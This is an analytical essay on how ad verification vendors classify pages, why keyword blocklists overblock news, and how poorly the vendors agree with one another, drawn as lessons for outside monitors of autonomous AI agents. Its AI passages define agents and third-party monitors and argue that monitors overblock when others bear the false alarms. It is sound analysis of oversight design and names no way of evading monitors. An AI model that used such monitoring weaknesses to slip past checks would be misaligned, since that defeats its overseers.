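# What advertising's outside checkers can teach us about third-party monitoring of autonomous AI agents

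## How advertisers pay outsiders to check their ads

Outside organisations that monitor AI agents (roughly, AI systems that act on their own for a company or a person) can learn from online advertising, where outside companies already check automated output at scale. Software buys and places the ads, and advertisers don't usually see the pages where they run. Advertisers therefore pay companies called ad verification vendors to check where their ads appear and whether people see them. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) are two of the largest.

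DoubleVerify measured about 9.5 trillion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, or roughly 26 billion a day. The company had 1,231 employees at the end of that year, which works out to some 20 million ads a day per employee, far too many for people to check individually. People write the categories, build the classifiers and review some material by hand, and software does the rest. The software therefore repeats any mistake in a category or rule on every page that fits it, faster than any reviewer could follow.

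### One ad, from page load to invoice

When a reader opens an article on a news site, the page has an empty slot for an ad. A supply-side platform, software that sells ad space for publishers, auctions the slot by sending out a bid request, a short message that contains the page's address or, inside an app, the app's identifier. The auction is for one impression, which is one showing of one ad to one visitor. The industry buys, checks and bills ads by the impression. A demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for ad space on an advertiser's behalf, receives the request and decides whether to bid.

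*Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026), a guide on the trade news site PPC Land, divides the checking into classification, enforcement and verification. Vendors classify pages, apps and videos in advance because the ad auction closes in milliseconds, too quickly to read and judge an article. They crawl each one, assign it a category and, in most systems, add a risk level. In the simplest form of enforcement, which the trade calls pre-bid filtering, the demand-side platform (DSP) looks up the address in a cache of these scores, compares the score with the advertiser's settings, and bids or declines.

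The lookup has some weaknesses. A page that no vendor has crawled has no score, so the advertiser has to decide how to treat it. Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, offers an option in its IAS settings to block unrated pages. The address in the bid request can also be too short to identify the page. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, gives the example of an auction that carries only the main address of the sports site ESPN, when the ad would run on an article about a basketball player's shooting streak. Sellers also declare these addresses themselves. The standard protocol for these auctions, as Rijo explains, has fields in which a seller can list the advertisers it does not want, but no standard field for a safety or suitability score, so the score has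 to come separately, as vendor data inside the DSP.

If the DSP bids and wins, the ad is sent to the reader's device wrapped in a vendor's tag, a piece of code that runs where the ad appears. Under IAB's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017), the impression counts only if the ad file has reached the device and at least begun to appear on the page. The tag can usually gather more than the DSP had, most importantly the page's full address, which the vendor can use to find the article's text. Depending on the advertiser's settings, the tag can block the ad, so that a neutral substitute fills the slot, or let the ad run and record what surrounded it. The vendor still has only a partial view, because browser makers have restricted what code inside an ad frame can learn about the page around it. IAB warned in 2020 that tags would increasingly obtain only the site's domain.

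After the ads run, the vendor goes through the records, removes visits that should not count as human, and tells the advertiser how often the ads broke its rules. This verification stage is usually called post-serve measurement, or post-bid.

The last step is billing, where a late verdict can cost the advertiser money. Depending on the deal, an impression becomes billable when the DSP wins the auction, when the ad file downloads, when it begins to render or when it has rendered in full. IAB advised advertisers to find out which applies to them. A tag blocks an ad only after the auction is over. IAB wrote that most blocking happens at this stage and that the advertiser still pays for the space, even though a substitute ran in it.

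An advertiser can learn that some of its ads ran in bad places but not which ones. Vendors report flagged impressions in aggregate, without an identifier for each one, which IAB counted as a main failure of the system. DSPs also usually keep their logs for no more than seven days. The report is therefore mainly useful for guiding later purchases. The vendor traces the bad pages to the accounts that sold them, and the DSP stops buying from those accounts. In IAB's example, a buyer cannot prevent the first $100 from reaching an unwanted publisher but can prevent another $100,000 from going there.

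Executives of IAS and DoubleVerify co-chaired the group that wrote IAB's guide, which makes the guide's admissions about these gaps more credible and its success stories somewhat less so. In one of those stories, an IT manufacturer's share of risky impressions fell from 11.7% to 1.2% after it adopted pre-bid filtering. If the same vendor supplied both the filter and the measurement, the drop mostly shows that the vendor's two products agree with each other, and both could be wrong about which impressions are risky.

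### What the vendors look for

Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that no advertiser should fund. The industry's shared list of such content, called the "floor", came from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019. The 2020 version has 11 categories, ranging from adult content to terrorism, and three tiers of risk above them. Brand suitability is an advertiser's own choice about lawful but sensitive content. In IAB's examples, a drinks company may be happy to advertise beside an article on wines for Thanksgiving turkey but not beside one that ranks drinks by how fast they get people drunk, and a maker of candy bars may not want to appear next to an explainer on diabetes. DoubleVerify offers its customers more than 100 categories to avoid, including natural disasters and politics.

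The difference affects what counts as a mistake. Every advertiser would agree that a vendor is wrong to pass terrorist propaganda as safe. But flagging a report on an earthquake can be right for an airline and wrong for an insurer, so a critic first has to know which settings the advertiser chose. A good part of the dispute over verification is about pages like the earthquake report.

To detect invalid traffic, the vendor judges the visitor rather than the page. Invalid traffic means visits that should not count as human views. It is "general" if lists of known bots catch it, as they would a search engine's crawler that announces itself, and "sophisticated" if catching it takes further analysis, as with a bot that imitates a person's behaviour. The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US organisation that audits named measurement services and accredits them within a stated scope, sets the rules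 for finding and removing both kinds. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) applies to every measurement company that submits to such an audit. Lists of known bots go out of date quickly. DoubleVerify says it identifies over 24 million active fraudulent device signatures each day and sends updates to its partners nearly a hundred times a day.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, by flagging something acceptable, or commit a miss, by passing something it should have flagged. IAB calls these false positives and false negatives, and gives an example of each. A filter that looks for the word "shooting" blocks an article on a meteor shower because the article's address contains "shooting stars". A filter that reads addresses lets an ad appear with a news report on a fatal crash involving a suspected drunk driver, because the report's address contains only a number.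 Both filters worked as configured, but they judged the article by its address. A vendor can avoid this error by analysing the whole page, though that takes more work per page.

### Who pays, who acts and who bears a mistake

Usually the advertiser writes the policy, an agency configures it, the DSP applies it, and the vendor supplies the classification, so the vendor has less power than its position suggests. Before the bid, the vendor's score prevents a bid only if the advertiser has turned on the filter and the DSP acts on the score. After the bid, a blocking tag can withhold the advertiser's own ad, but the page stays up and other advertisers may keep funding it. Publishers and platforms moderate their content under their own rules, and the large platforms also offer their own controls, such as Meta's inventory filter.

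Coverage also depends on the buyer. Someone at the agency typically attaches the measurement tags to each placement by hand. IAB noted that buyers sometimes skip campaigns they consider reliable, so nobody tests whether those campaigns are.

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads measured. When an advertiser buys the service through a DSP, the DSP collects the fee, keeps part of it and passes on the rest. Publishers and supply-side platforms also pay to use DoubleVerify's data to check the ad space they sell. In its results for the year, DoubleVerify (2026) reported $71.3 million from these sellers, somewhat under a tenth of its revenue. Its annual report lists Google and The Trade Desk, a large independent DSP, both as partners that carry its products and as competitors that offer their own measurement.

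Errors hurt some parties more than others. A false alarm before the bid loses the publisher a sale and the advertiser a reader it wanted to reach. A false alarm from a blocking tag can leave the advertiser paying for space where its ad never appears. If the vendor misses offending material, the advertiser's name appears beside it and the advertiser's money goes to whoever produced it. A vendor paid a fixed fee per thousand appears to earn the same whether its verdicts are right or wrong, and to lose money from its errors only if customers notice them and leave.

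Whether an advertiser should worry more about blocking acceptable pages (overblocking) or missing unacceptable ones depends on what it sells. IAB's guide advises advertisers under legal restrictions to accept overblocking, because a single miss, such as a beer ad shown to children or a cannabis ad shown in the wrong state, could bring a fine. For advertisers with only ordinary preferences about context, it ranks overblocking as the worse error, because lost reach hurts them more than a few awkward placements. The publisher has no say in this choice, though it bears much of the cost. IAB also recommended that every seller have the same data and categorisation details as the buyer, which suggests that sellers did not already have them.

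### From checking delivery to judging content

Vendors were checking ads before anyone agreed on what they should look for. DoubleVerify dates from 2008. In 2012 IAB and the MRC issued common rules because vendors worked in inconsistent ways and their numbers did not match. The archived summary of the *Guidelines for the Conduct of Ad Verification* defines the service as technology to ensure that ads appear on the intended sites and reach the intended audience. IAB's full text lists five services: site context, geographic targeting, placement on the page, the separation of competing brands, and fraud. Rijo points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the guidelines.

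*IAB Issues Ad Verification Guidelines*, a trade press report from MediaPost, says the 2012 rules advised building blocking only into the systems that serve ads, so that the decision to block is made before the ad goes out. In 2020, IAB was still explaining to advertisers that most blocking happened after the bid.

Brand safety became a widely known term in advertising in 2017, when the Times of London reported that ads from large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. By the newspaper's count, more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending. Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, apologised publicly on March 20. The next day Google announced stricter content policies and controls that let advertisers exclude material across their whole account.

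The written definitions came after that. In September 2018 the American Association of Advertising Agencies published a safety floor and a suitability framework with 13 categories, and the MRC finished its requirements for analysing images, video and audio. GARM's floor followed in 2020. That September the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies companies against fraud and other abuses in digital advertising, launched a brand safety certificate with more than 110 companies listed. The vendors were in business before any of these definitions existed, and much of the work on the definitions was a response to a single embarrassment on one platform.

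### Prices, volumes and owners in late 2026

DoubleVerify took in $748.3 million in 2025, 14% more than the year before. It made $427.3 million from what it calls activation, the evaluation of ads that customers buy through DSPs and social platforms, and $249.7 million from measuring ads that customers buy directly from publishers, streaming services and social platforms. It charged seven cents per thousand ads measured. The two advertiser lines total $677 million, which over 9.5 trillion ads also comes to a little over seven cents per thousand, or about $71 per million verdicts, too little to pay people to judge individual ads.

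The price of checking each ad is falling slowly as the volume rises. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company measured 11% more ads than a year earlier and earned 2% less for each thousand, on revenue of $205.6 million. In August, a smaller rival, FouAnalytics, announced unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year. At DoubleVerify's average rate, that sum would pay for measuring about 29 billion ads. It is less than half of what DoubleVerify's hundred largest customers paid on average in 2025.

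Integral Ad Science (IAS) is harder to compare because it counts a different unit. *IAS's 21st Media Quality Report* (2026) puts the company's volume at over 300 billion "daily digital interactions" rather than ads measured, so the figure does not mean that IAS is ten times the size of its rival.

Both companies have recently left the stock market. The private equity firm Novacap bought IAS in December 2025 for $1.9 billion, according to BriefGlance's *Integral Ad Science Holding Corp*. In August 2026, Nielsen, the audience measurement company whose ratings set the price of much US television advertising, agreed to buy DoubleVerify for about $2.15 billion. *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that stockholders approved the sale on October 29 and that it closed on November 30, at $13.60 a share in cash. A small consequence is that the public may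 lose its best source of information about the trade. The price per thousand, the split between buyers and sellers and the number of ads measured all come from filings that a listed company had to make, and Rijo expects DoubleVerify to stop publishing its accounts.

Nielsen promoted its acquisition of DoubleVerify on the promise of independence. Roseveare (2026), in *Nielsen acquires DoubleVerify for $2.15bn*, quotes Nielsen's chief executive, Karthik Rao, promising "a truly independent, end-to-end partner", and on completion Nielsen announced that DoubleVerify would keep its name and operate independently of the group's other businesses. DoubleVerify's annual report had listed Nielsen among its main competitors, and Nielsen's customers include platforms and content creators as well as advertisers. A week after the closing, nobody can know whether the new owner will change any of DoubleVerify's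 verdicts. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, also welcomed the idea that buyers and sellers would no longer have to reconcile data from several vendors. That would save them trouble, but it would also remove one of the few ways customers find out that a vendor is wrong.

### Agents and third-party monitors

In 2025 DoubleVerify launched tools that identify AI agents and chatbots among the visitors to an ad, so that advertisers can tell their activity from a person's. These tools extend the older work on invalid traffic, but they do not check whether an agent is doing what it should, which is what matters to whoever sent it out.

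An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A third-party monitor is an organisation that watches a system's outputs and belongs to neither the system's maker nor its user. DoubleVerify is a third-party monitor for ads, since it belongs to neither the platforms whose software places them nor the advertisers who use that software. An embedded assessor, which is an outside evaluator with standing access inside an AI company, would also qualify if it watched what the system does in use as well as testing it before release.

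## Keyword blocklists and the news pages they block

A keyword blocklist is a list of words that an advertiser or its agency picks to keep ads off any page containing them. Software from a vendor such as Integral Ad Science checks the page for each word and, if it finds a match, declines the bid or withholds the ad, whatever the page is about.

Systems differ in where they look for the words. IAS research reported by Storyboard18, a marketing news site, describes keyword technology as reading only the page's address. Other systems search the article's text, where a common word is much more likely to appear. *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019), a report from the ad verification vendor CHEQ, says commonly used blocklists would have blocked a New York Times story on the first image of a black hole because it mentioned a "violent" jet of energy. They would also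 have blocked a Times reporter's account of giving up his phone because it mentioned alcohol. Some filters match parts of words. The publisher Hearst told CHEQ that stories about Meghan Markle regularly set off the lists because her title, Duchess of Sussex, contains "sex".

### How a list reaches thousands of words

In 2019 the investment company Fidelity had a blocklist of more than 400 words, including "bomb", "immigration", "racism" and "Trump", according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Beet.TV (2019) summarised. CHEQ's *Brand Safety Blocklist Report* says that advertisers uploaded far longer lists, of 2,000 words and in some cases as many as 4,000. In July 2019 more than 1,000 advertisers blocked "shooting", 500 blocked "Trump" and 314 blocked "ISIS", according to IAS figures in MediaPost's *Lifestyle Content On The Rise As More Brands Block Keywords*. More advertisers blocked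 the sitting president's name than a terrorist group's, so many were using the lists to avoid controversy in general.

Advertisers add keywords to their blocklists after terrible events. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, they blocked the city's name and "Mandalay Bay", the hotel the gunman fired from, according to Integral Ad Science (IAS) data reported by Digital Content Next (2019), a trade body for publishers. After the attacks in Britain that year, they blocked "Manchester", "London Bridge" and "Ariana Grande", and IAS found that advertisers were still blocking those terms in 2019. By then, most of the pages they blocked with those terms were ordinary coverage of the city, the bridge and the singer.

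A week after the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, several American sports publishers noticed that their revenue was down during the National Football League draft, when interest in their pages should have been high. AdExchanger's *Ad Buyers Beware, This Article Includes At Least 4 Words* traces the loss to buyers who had blocked "Notre Dame", which is also the name of a university with several players in the draft. Some advertisers also blocked "Paris". Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, says many of them ended up blocking Reuters' coverage of the Paris Olympics five years later.

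Digital Content Next advised advertisers to review their lists at least once a quarter, but many don't. A buyer has an obvious reason to add a word the day after an attack, but nothing later prompts anyone to remove it, because ads that never ran produce no complaints. Whoever deletes "Manchester" gets no credit if all goes well and some of the blame if an ad then appears beside a report on a bombing. Publishers have a reason to complain, but they usually can't see the list. Kelly Facer, an executive at the military news publisher Sightline Media, told CHEQ that finding out why a campaign was not delivering was a "guessing game" until someone chose to disclose the cause.

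### The test on Reuters' pages

The most recent figures come from Integral Ad Science (IAS) and the news agency Reuters. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reported them at a time when publishers hoped advertisers would give up their blocklists in 2026. IAS started with pages on Reuters.com that it rated low or medium risk. Its own page-reading classifier, Context Control, would have let ads run on these pages. The rating covered 12 standard brand safety segments, according to IAS. IAS then checked how many of the pages would also have triggered a typical keyword blocklist.

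A keyword list would have blocked 54% of the pages in the news section, which IAS tested the previous June, and 4.27% of those in the lifestyle section, tested in September. One of the lifestyle pages was about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, and its address contained the word "shot". The lifestyle pages that a list would have blocked accounted for 13.5% of the section's ad impressions, about three times their share of the pages, so they were more popular than most.

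Srishti Gupta, chief product officer at IAS, warned that 54% of the news pages does not mean 54% of the impressions, because some pages draw far more readers than others. IAS also ran no live campaigns, so the test shows what a list would do to Reuters if an advertiser used it, but not how many advertisers do. Andraos declined to say what the lists cost Reuters.

IAS supplied both sides of this comparison and sells the one that came out better. It chose what counted as a typical list and used its own product to judge which pages were acceptable. The 54% is the rate at which an old product disagrees with a newer one, and some of the disagreements could be misses by the newer one. AI classifiers from different vendors also give conflicting results on news, as the title of *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) suggests. The published examples are easy ones, such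 as a medical breakthrough blocked for the word "drug". An advertiser might reasonably disagree with IAS about a sober report on an air raid.

The company's account of the test ends by inviting readers to talk to a sales representative. Its main selling point is that replacing seven common keywords with Context Control would cut blocked content by an estimated 58%. The French version of the page, Integral Ad Science's *+58 % de contenu supplémentaire accessible en remplaçant les listes de mots-clés*, gives the figure as 58% more content for advertisers, which is a different quantity. If the cut applied to the 54% of news pages that were blocked, about 23% of news pages would remain blocked, and the share open to ads would rise from 46% to 77%, a gain of roughly two-thirds. On either reading, a few words cause most of the blocking. An advertiser could recover many of those pages by deleting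 the seven words without buying Context Control, but it would then have no filter for the content those words were meant to block.

### Two older figures

In 2019 CHEQ estimated that keyword lists cost US publishers $2.8 billion that year. It had commissioned the study and carried it out with the business school of the University of Baltimore. The researchers judged that 40% of the content on premium news sites was neutral enough for leading advertisers, that lists wrongly blocked 57% of this neutral content, and that 80% of the ads on such sites were subject to a list. CHEQ said it applied these rates to the $12 billion that advertisers spent on US online news:

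$12 billion × 0.40 × 0.57 × 0.80 = $2.19 billion

This falls well short of the published figure. Without the 80% factor, the result is $2.74 billion, which is close, and CHEQ's estimates for Britain, Japan and Australia also fit only if that factor is left out. CHEQ seems to have calculated the loss as though every ad on a news site were subject to a blocklist.

The method also treats a blocked article as a total loss, but another advertiser may buy the space, perhaps for less, and when a tag blocks an ad after the auction, the publisher may still get its money. On the other hand, CHEQ counted only neutral content and excluded the remaining 60%, including most reporting on crime and war, as pages that advertisers were entitled to refuse. Publishing executives told CHEQ that they could lose between 10% and 30% of the revenue from a single campaign. Their estimates are rougher but come from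 people who see the accounts.

CHEQ had a commercial reason to publish a large number, since it described the lists as the work of "first-generation" verification companies, its older competitors. The 2026 paper on inconsistent classification still repeats the figure, and AdExchanger's article on the Reuters test attributes it to Stagwell, an advertising group. The figure is best taken as a rough guess about 2019 from an interested party.

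In February 2020, "coronavirus" rose from eighth to second place on the blocklists applied to news publishers, behind "Trump", according to IAS data in Digiday's *Coronavirus climbs up keyword block lists, squeezing news publishers’ programmatic revenues*. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* cites figures that BuzzFeed obtained for one unnamed brand. IAS blocked 3% of the brand's ads on the New York Times site in January, 6% in February and 36% in March. On the Washington Post's site, IAS blocked 45% of the brand's ads in March.

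Oracle's *Brand safety, suitability, and responsible media* (2022) reports that 76% of the content containing the word "coronavirus" met its safety standard but lost bids because of the word. Oracle gives no sample size or dates, and it promotes its own "contextual intelligence" as the remedy. The finding is still easy to believe, because within weeks the virus was part of the background to stories about schools, sport and business, and a word that appears in most of the news is little help in judging any one page.

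### An outsider tries to read the lists

By early 2021 Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, thought it had found many companies' blocklists in archived copies of news pages. It had collected the labels that vendors' code left in the pages. Some described the article, such as "gv_death_injury". Others joined a company's name to what looked like an abbreviation of "negative", such as "IBM_neg" and "neg_mastercard", and Adalytics took these for the companies' own lists. The Mastercard label was on more than 10,000 of 22,722 New York Times articles, which was more than had the vendor's label for "safe".

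IAS replied that the data were "in fact, not advertiser keyword blocklists", and on February 2, 2021 Adalytics put the reply at the top of its article. Adalytics had warned from the start that it was guessing at the meaning of bits of code, and had asked readers to correct it. IAS did not say in its reply what the labels were for. The reply also settles little about the Mastercard label, which came from an Oracle product. It does not address Adalytics' separate count of articles that vendors had labelled unsafe, which for Oracle's product came to 30.3% of the New York Times sample. However, an unsafe label does not prove that any advertiser withheld an ad.

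Adalytics made a reasonable guess from the only evidence it could get. To count false alarms properly, it would have needed the advertisers' lists, the vendors' definitions and the publishers' sales records, and no outsider had all of these.

### Why it pays to block

An invented example shows why an advertiser might block so much. Suppose that skipping a page costs the advertiser 0.2 cents, the trouble of finding a similar reader elsewhere, and that one bad placement costs it $50 on average in complaints, staff time and lost goodwill. If *p* is the chance that the page is bad, running the ad costs the advertiser an expected *p* × $50. Blocking is cheaper whenever

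*p* > $0.002 / $50 = 0.00004

or 1 in 25,000. At that threshold the advertiser turns away 24,999 acceptable pages for every bad one, and by its own accounts it is right to do so.

This calculation leaves out the publisher's loss, which CHEQ calls a negative externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone who did not choose it. If the publisher loses one cent each time a page is skipped, the total cost of skipping it is 1.2 cents, and blocking makes sense only above a risk of about 1 in 4,200. That threshold is six times as high as before, but it would still mean refusing a page on very slight suspicion. The $50 assumed for a bad placement affects the result more than the publisher's cent does, so the case for blocking news depends heavily on how much harm a bad placement really does, and on which placements are bad.

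### Whether hard news harms the brand beside it

Advertisers have reason to think a bad placement can harm them by far more than the price of the ad. Only a few people may see the placement itself, but one screenshot can reach millions, as advertisers learned from the YouTube scandal of 2017. In 2019, Joe Barone, who ran brand safety in the Americas for the media buying company GroupM, admitted to losing good pages. He said the job sometimes requires you to "leave a little meat on the bone". He did not like it, but thought the tools of the time allowed nothing better.

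Experiments support part of this caution. In *Brands in Unsafe Places*, Grewal, Vana and Stephen (2025) showed some participants a Nissan and Disney ad playing over a video of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, while others only read about the placement. Both groups rated Nissan at about 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 among people who saw the ad by itself. A placement that hardly anyone saw can apparently still hurt a brand if people hear about it. In a survey experiment described in *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation*, people also wanted a company's products less once they learned that its ads had helped to fund misinformation.

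Grewal and her colleagues also tested whether negative but safe content does the same damage as unsafe content. They divided 327 people among three versions of a real brand's ad. The brand scored 3.80 beside unsafe content, 4.47 beside negative but safe content, and 4.49 beside safe content. The difference between the last two is negligible. The line between harmful content and journalism is not clean, however. In two of their other experiments, ratings also fell beside "unsafe" material about the health effects of vaping and recent antisemitic behaviour in the United States, both subjects that newspapers cover.

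In a larger survey focused on news, Stagwell (2024) had its own research firm, HarrisX, ask 49,990 American adults about brands whose ads ran beside various stories. Among the youngest adults, 65% said they would consider buying from a brand placed beside an article on the conflict in the Middle East, against 67% for crime and 69% for sports. Among mothers, an article with "subway shooting" in its headline did two points worse than one on business. The Current reports at least one exception to these small gaps: Republicans were less favourable to ads beside stories about Joe Biden. The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic* reports that a British repeat of the study found gaps of under three points overall.

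Stagwell campaigns for advertising in news, so its surveys deserve some suspicion, and the four-point gap is small but not negligible. Companies that sell brand protection also have an interest. In 2018, a year before it estimated the cost of overblocking, CHEQ took part in a survey of more than 2,000 consumers with BMW and two units of the advertising group IPG. Research Live's *Brands hit by ads appearing near negative content* (2018) reports that the survey found ads near negative content, such as a school shooting, reduced people's intent to associate with the brand by a factor of 2.8. A vendor selling a subtler filter benefits if advertisers fear both bad placements and crude blocklists.

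Academic results are mixed on whether nearby content harms an ad. Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), in *Brand safety*, had 200 people watch short ads before violent, sexual, extremist or neutral videos, and found no effect on attitudes to the brand or memory for the ad. However, each ad ran before its video, and the paper cites earlier research in which violent or sexual television programmes made the ads shown during them less effective. Rogers (1983) used a mock tabloid newspaper and found that bad news lowered students' opinion of the advertised products and their intention to use them.

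On this evidence, a $50 loss is believable for an ad on a Klan leader's video but hard to defend for an ad on a Reuters report about a war. A keyword list can't distinguish between them. It also lets through some of the pages advertisers fear most, because an offensive page may not have a listed word in its address (Research Live, 2023). Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reports that well-known brands' ads appeared on pages with racist slurs in their titles, and that some of the brands Adalytics spoke to were paying for keyword exclusion at the time.

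### When someone else pays for the false alarm

In a survey of more than 1,000 chief executives and board directors in 14 countries, 69% said that brand safety measures were so overapplied that they hurt media outlets and advertisers (Fortune, 2025). Yet in July 2026 Michael Weaver, an executive at Al Jazeera, still described advertisers as "allergic to the news" (quoted in EMARKETER, *Why advertisers should rethink avoiding news publishers*, 2026). One likely reason advertisers still avoid news is that the staff who maintain blocklists are held responsible for embarrassing placements but not for the readers they fail to reach.

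A monitor, including one that watches AI agents, will tend to block too much if misses hurt its customer but false alarms hurt someone else. Better software only partly helps, because an advertiser that blocks at a risk of 1 in 25,000 will still refuse every page that a classifier cannot clear with near certainty, however good the classifier is. Outsiders hurt by false alarms need a way to see them and object. IAS offers publishers a service, Quality Connect, that shows them how buyers block their content, but publishers have this information only because IAS chose to provide it.

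A monitor's average error rate can also hide much higher rates in particular groups. Gupta told AdExchanger that keywords alone now block just 0.25% of the impressions on IAS's platform. Andraos, on the publisher's side, said that advertisers seem to use extensive lists "in the majority of cases". Both may be right, because Gupta's figure covers every kind of site, most of which rarely mention subjects such as bombings, and leaves out ads that another filter would have stopped anyway. The false alarms are concentrated on certain publishers. CHEQ found that lists flagged 73% of the neutral or positive articles on LGBTQ news sites, where words such as "lesbian" are part of the subject. An advertiser that sees only the 0.25% figure has no reason to change its list, but it might reconsider if the vendor also had to report the rate for each kind of publisher.

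## Three vendors rate the same news articles

Vendors such as IAS want advertisers to replace keyword blocklists with classifiers that read the whole page. The accuracy of these classifiers is hard to measure because there is no public set of news articles with agreed correct ratings. It is easier to check whether the classifiers agree with one another. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (May 2026) compares how DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle rate the same articles. Michael Smith and four colleagues at the New Jersey Institute of Technology wrote it with a co-author from the advertising technology company DeepSee.io.

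### Reading the ratings from page code

Outsiders can't see the ratings that DSPs use, because vendors send them from one server to another. But some publishers also connect a vendor's tool to Google Ad Manager, the software that chooses which ads to show on their pages. When someone opens an article there, the page requests a rating from the vendor and passes it to Google. Both messages go through the browser, so a researcher who opens the article can read them.

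Smith and colleagues started from a list of 5,397 news sites, visited the 250 most popular and found ratings on 55 of them. An anonymous publisher supplied articles from four more. The researchers dropped eight sites that redirected to subscription pages or were not in English, which left 51. They collected about 100 recent articles from most of these through Google News. Their crawler retrieved the advertising data of 4,352 articles, of which 3,219 had a rating from at least one of the three vendors.

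Many of the ratings were numeric codes. Adalytics had guessed at the meaning of similar labels in 2021, and IAS disputed its interpretation. Smith and colleagues decoded the ratings with a DSP's help, so their data are more trustworthy. But the data cover only publishers that chose to load a vendor's tool, and they do not show whether any advertiser acted on a rating.

Oracle rated 1,053 of the articles and called 22.2% of them unsafe. DoubleVerify rated 1,261 and called 35.5% unsafe, and IAS rated 1,666 and called 53.7% unsafe. At least one vendor flagged 1,416 of the 3,219 articles, or 43.99%. The share was 52.14% on sites that publish general or breaking news and 32.67% on sites that cover a single subject, such as business or cars.

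These shares don't reliably show which vendor is strictest, because each vendor rated a different set of sites. For example, IAS flagged every Daily Mail article, and the other two vendors didn't rate that site. A fair comparison needs articles that more than one vendor rated, and there were 672 of them.

Two vendors rated 583 of these articles and disagreed on 22.98%. All three rated the other 89 and were not unanimous on 41.57%. Most of the increase comes from adding a third opinion. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair of vendors disagreed on two-thirds of 41.57%, or 27.7%. That is not far above the 22.98% for articles rated by two vendors.

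### Agreement beyond chance

Two vendors can agree often without reading a single page. If each of them flagged one page in five at random, they would still agree on 68% of pages, mostly because both had passed them. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for how consistently different raters classify the same material, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts would differ. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, about 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and negative if they agree less often.

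Suppose that two vendors rate the same 100 articles. Each flags 20, and 10 of the flagged articles are the same. The vendors then agree on 80 articles, the 10 that both flag and the 70 that neither does, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Between them they have issued 200 verdicts, 40 of them "unsafe" and 160 "safe". The chance that two verdicts drawn from this pool differ is

2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199) = 0.322

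and so

α = 1 − 0.20 / 0.322 = 0.38

An alpha of 0.38 is low, even though an agreement rate of 80% sounds respectable. The gap between the two measures grows when flags are rare. If each vendor flags only five of the 100 articles, and no two flag the same one, each pair still agrees on 90% of the articles, yet alpha is slightly below zero. Alpha would also be below zero for two monitors of AI agents that never caught the same misbehaviour.

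The three vendors did about as well as the pair in this example:

| Vendors compared | Disagreement on overall safety | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 14.06% of 249 articles | 0.53 |
| Oracle and IAS | 29.79% of 329 articles | 0.42 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 37.23% of 94 articles | 0.19 |
| All three | 41.57% of 89 articles | 0.35 |

The usual recommendation is an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. No pair of vendors came near either threshold. IAS and DoubleVerify disagreed 37% of the time, only modestly less than the roughly 46% that the figures imply would result from pairing their ratings at random.

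The thresholds may be too demanding here, though. They come from content analysis, in which researchers typically train several people to classify texts under the same written instructions. Each vendor follows its own instructions, so a low alpha could mean the vendors were judging the articles by different criteria.

### Different questions or different answers

The vendors disagreed partly because they used different categories. Oracle sorted articles into 10 categories, DoubleVerify into 17 and IAS into 29, and a vendor with more categories has more reasons to flag an article. IAS flagged 186 articles for politics and DoubleVerify flagged 125 for celebrity gossip, while Oracle had no category for either. IAS could therefore flag an election report that Oracle passed, without either vendor having made a mistake.

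Smith and colleagues also partly constructed the overall rating for IAS themselves. IAS doesn't normally give one, because each advertiser chooses which categories to avoid. The researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category, even as low risk. Few advertisers would want to avoid all 29 categories, so this rule probably inflates both IAS's 53.7% and its disagreements with the other vendors.

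The sample is also narrow in places. The 89 articles that all three vendors rated all came from forbes.com, as did the 94 that both IAS and DoubleVerify rated. The lowest alpha, 0.19, therefore measures only how much those two vendors agreed on articles from one business site.

The researchers matched only categories that clearly meant the same thing, such as "crime" at two vendors. This gave 369 cases in which at least one vendor had flagged an article in a matched category, and the vendors disagreed in 231 of them (62.6%). This rate leaves out all the articles that the vendors agreed to pass, so comparing it with the earlier 22.98% does not show that the vendors do worse on single categories. In the worked example, the two vendors agree on 80% of all articles but disagree on 20 of the 30 that either one flags (67%).

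Alpha does allow a comparison, and it shows that matching the categories did not solve the problem. Only two of the 19 comparisons scored above 0.67, and none reached 0.8. Some of the larger ones appear here with the two that did best:

| Category | Vendors | Disagreements among flagged cases | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | IAS and Oracle | 27 of 31 | 0.19 |
| Violence | IAS and DoubleVerify | 19 of 26 | 0.31 |
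| Crime | IAS and Oracle | 37 of 61 | 0.50 |
| Death, injury and military | IAS and Oracle | 35 of 63 | 0.55 |
| Death and injury | Oracle and DoubleVerify | 24 of 42 | 0.56 |
| Crime | IAS and DoubleVerify | 3 of 7 | 0.70 |
| Terrorism | Oracle and DoubleVerify | 5 of 12 | 0.73 |

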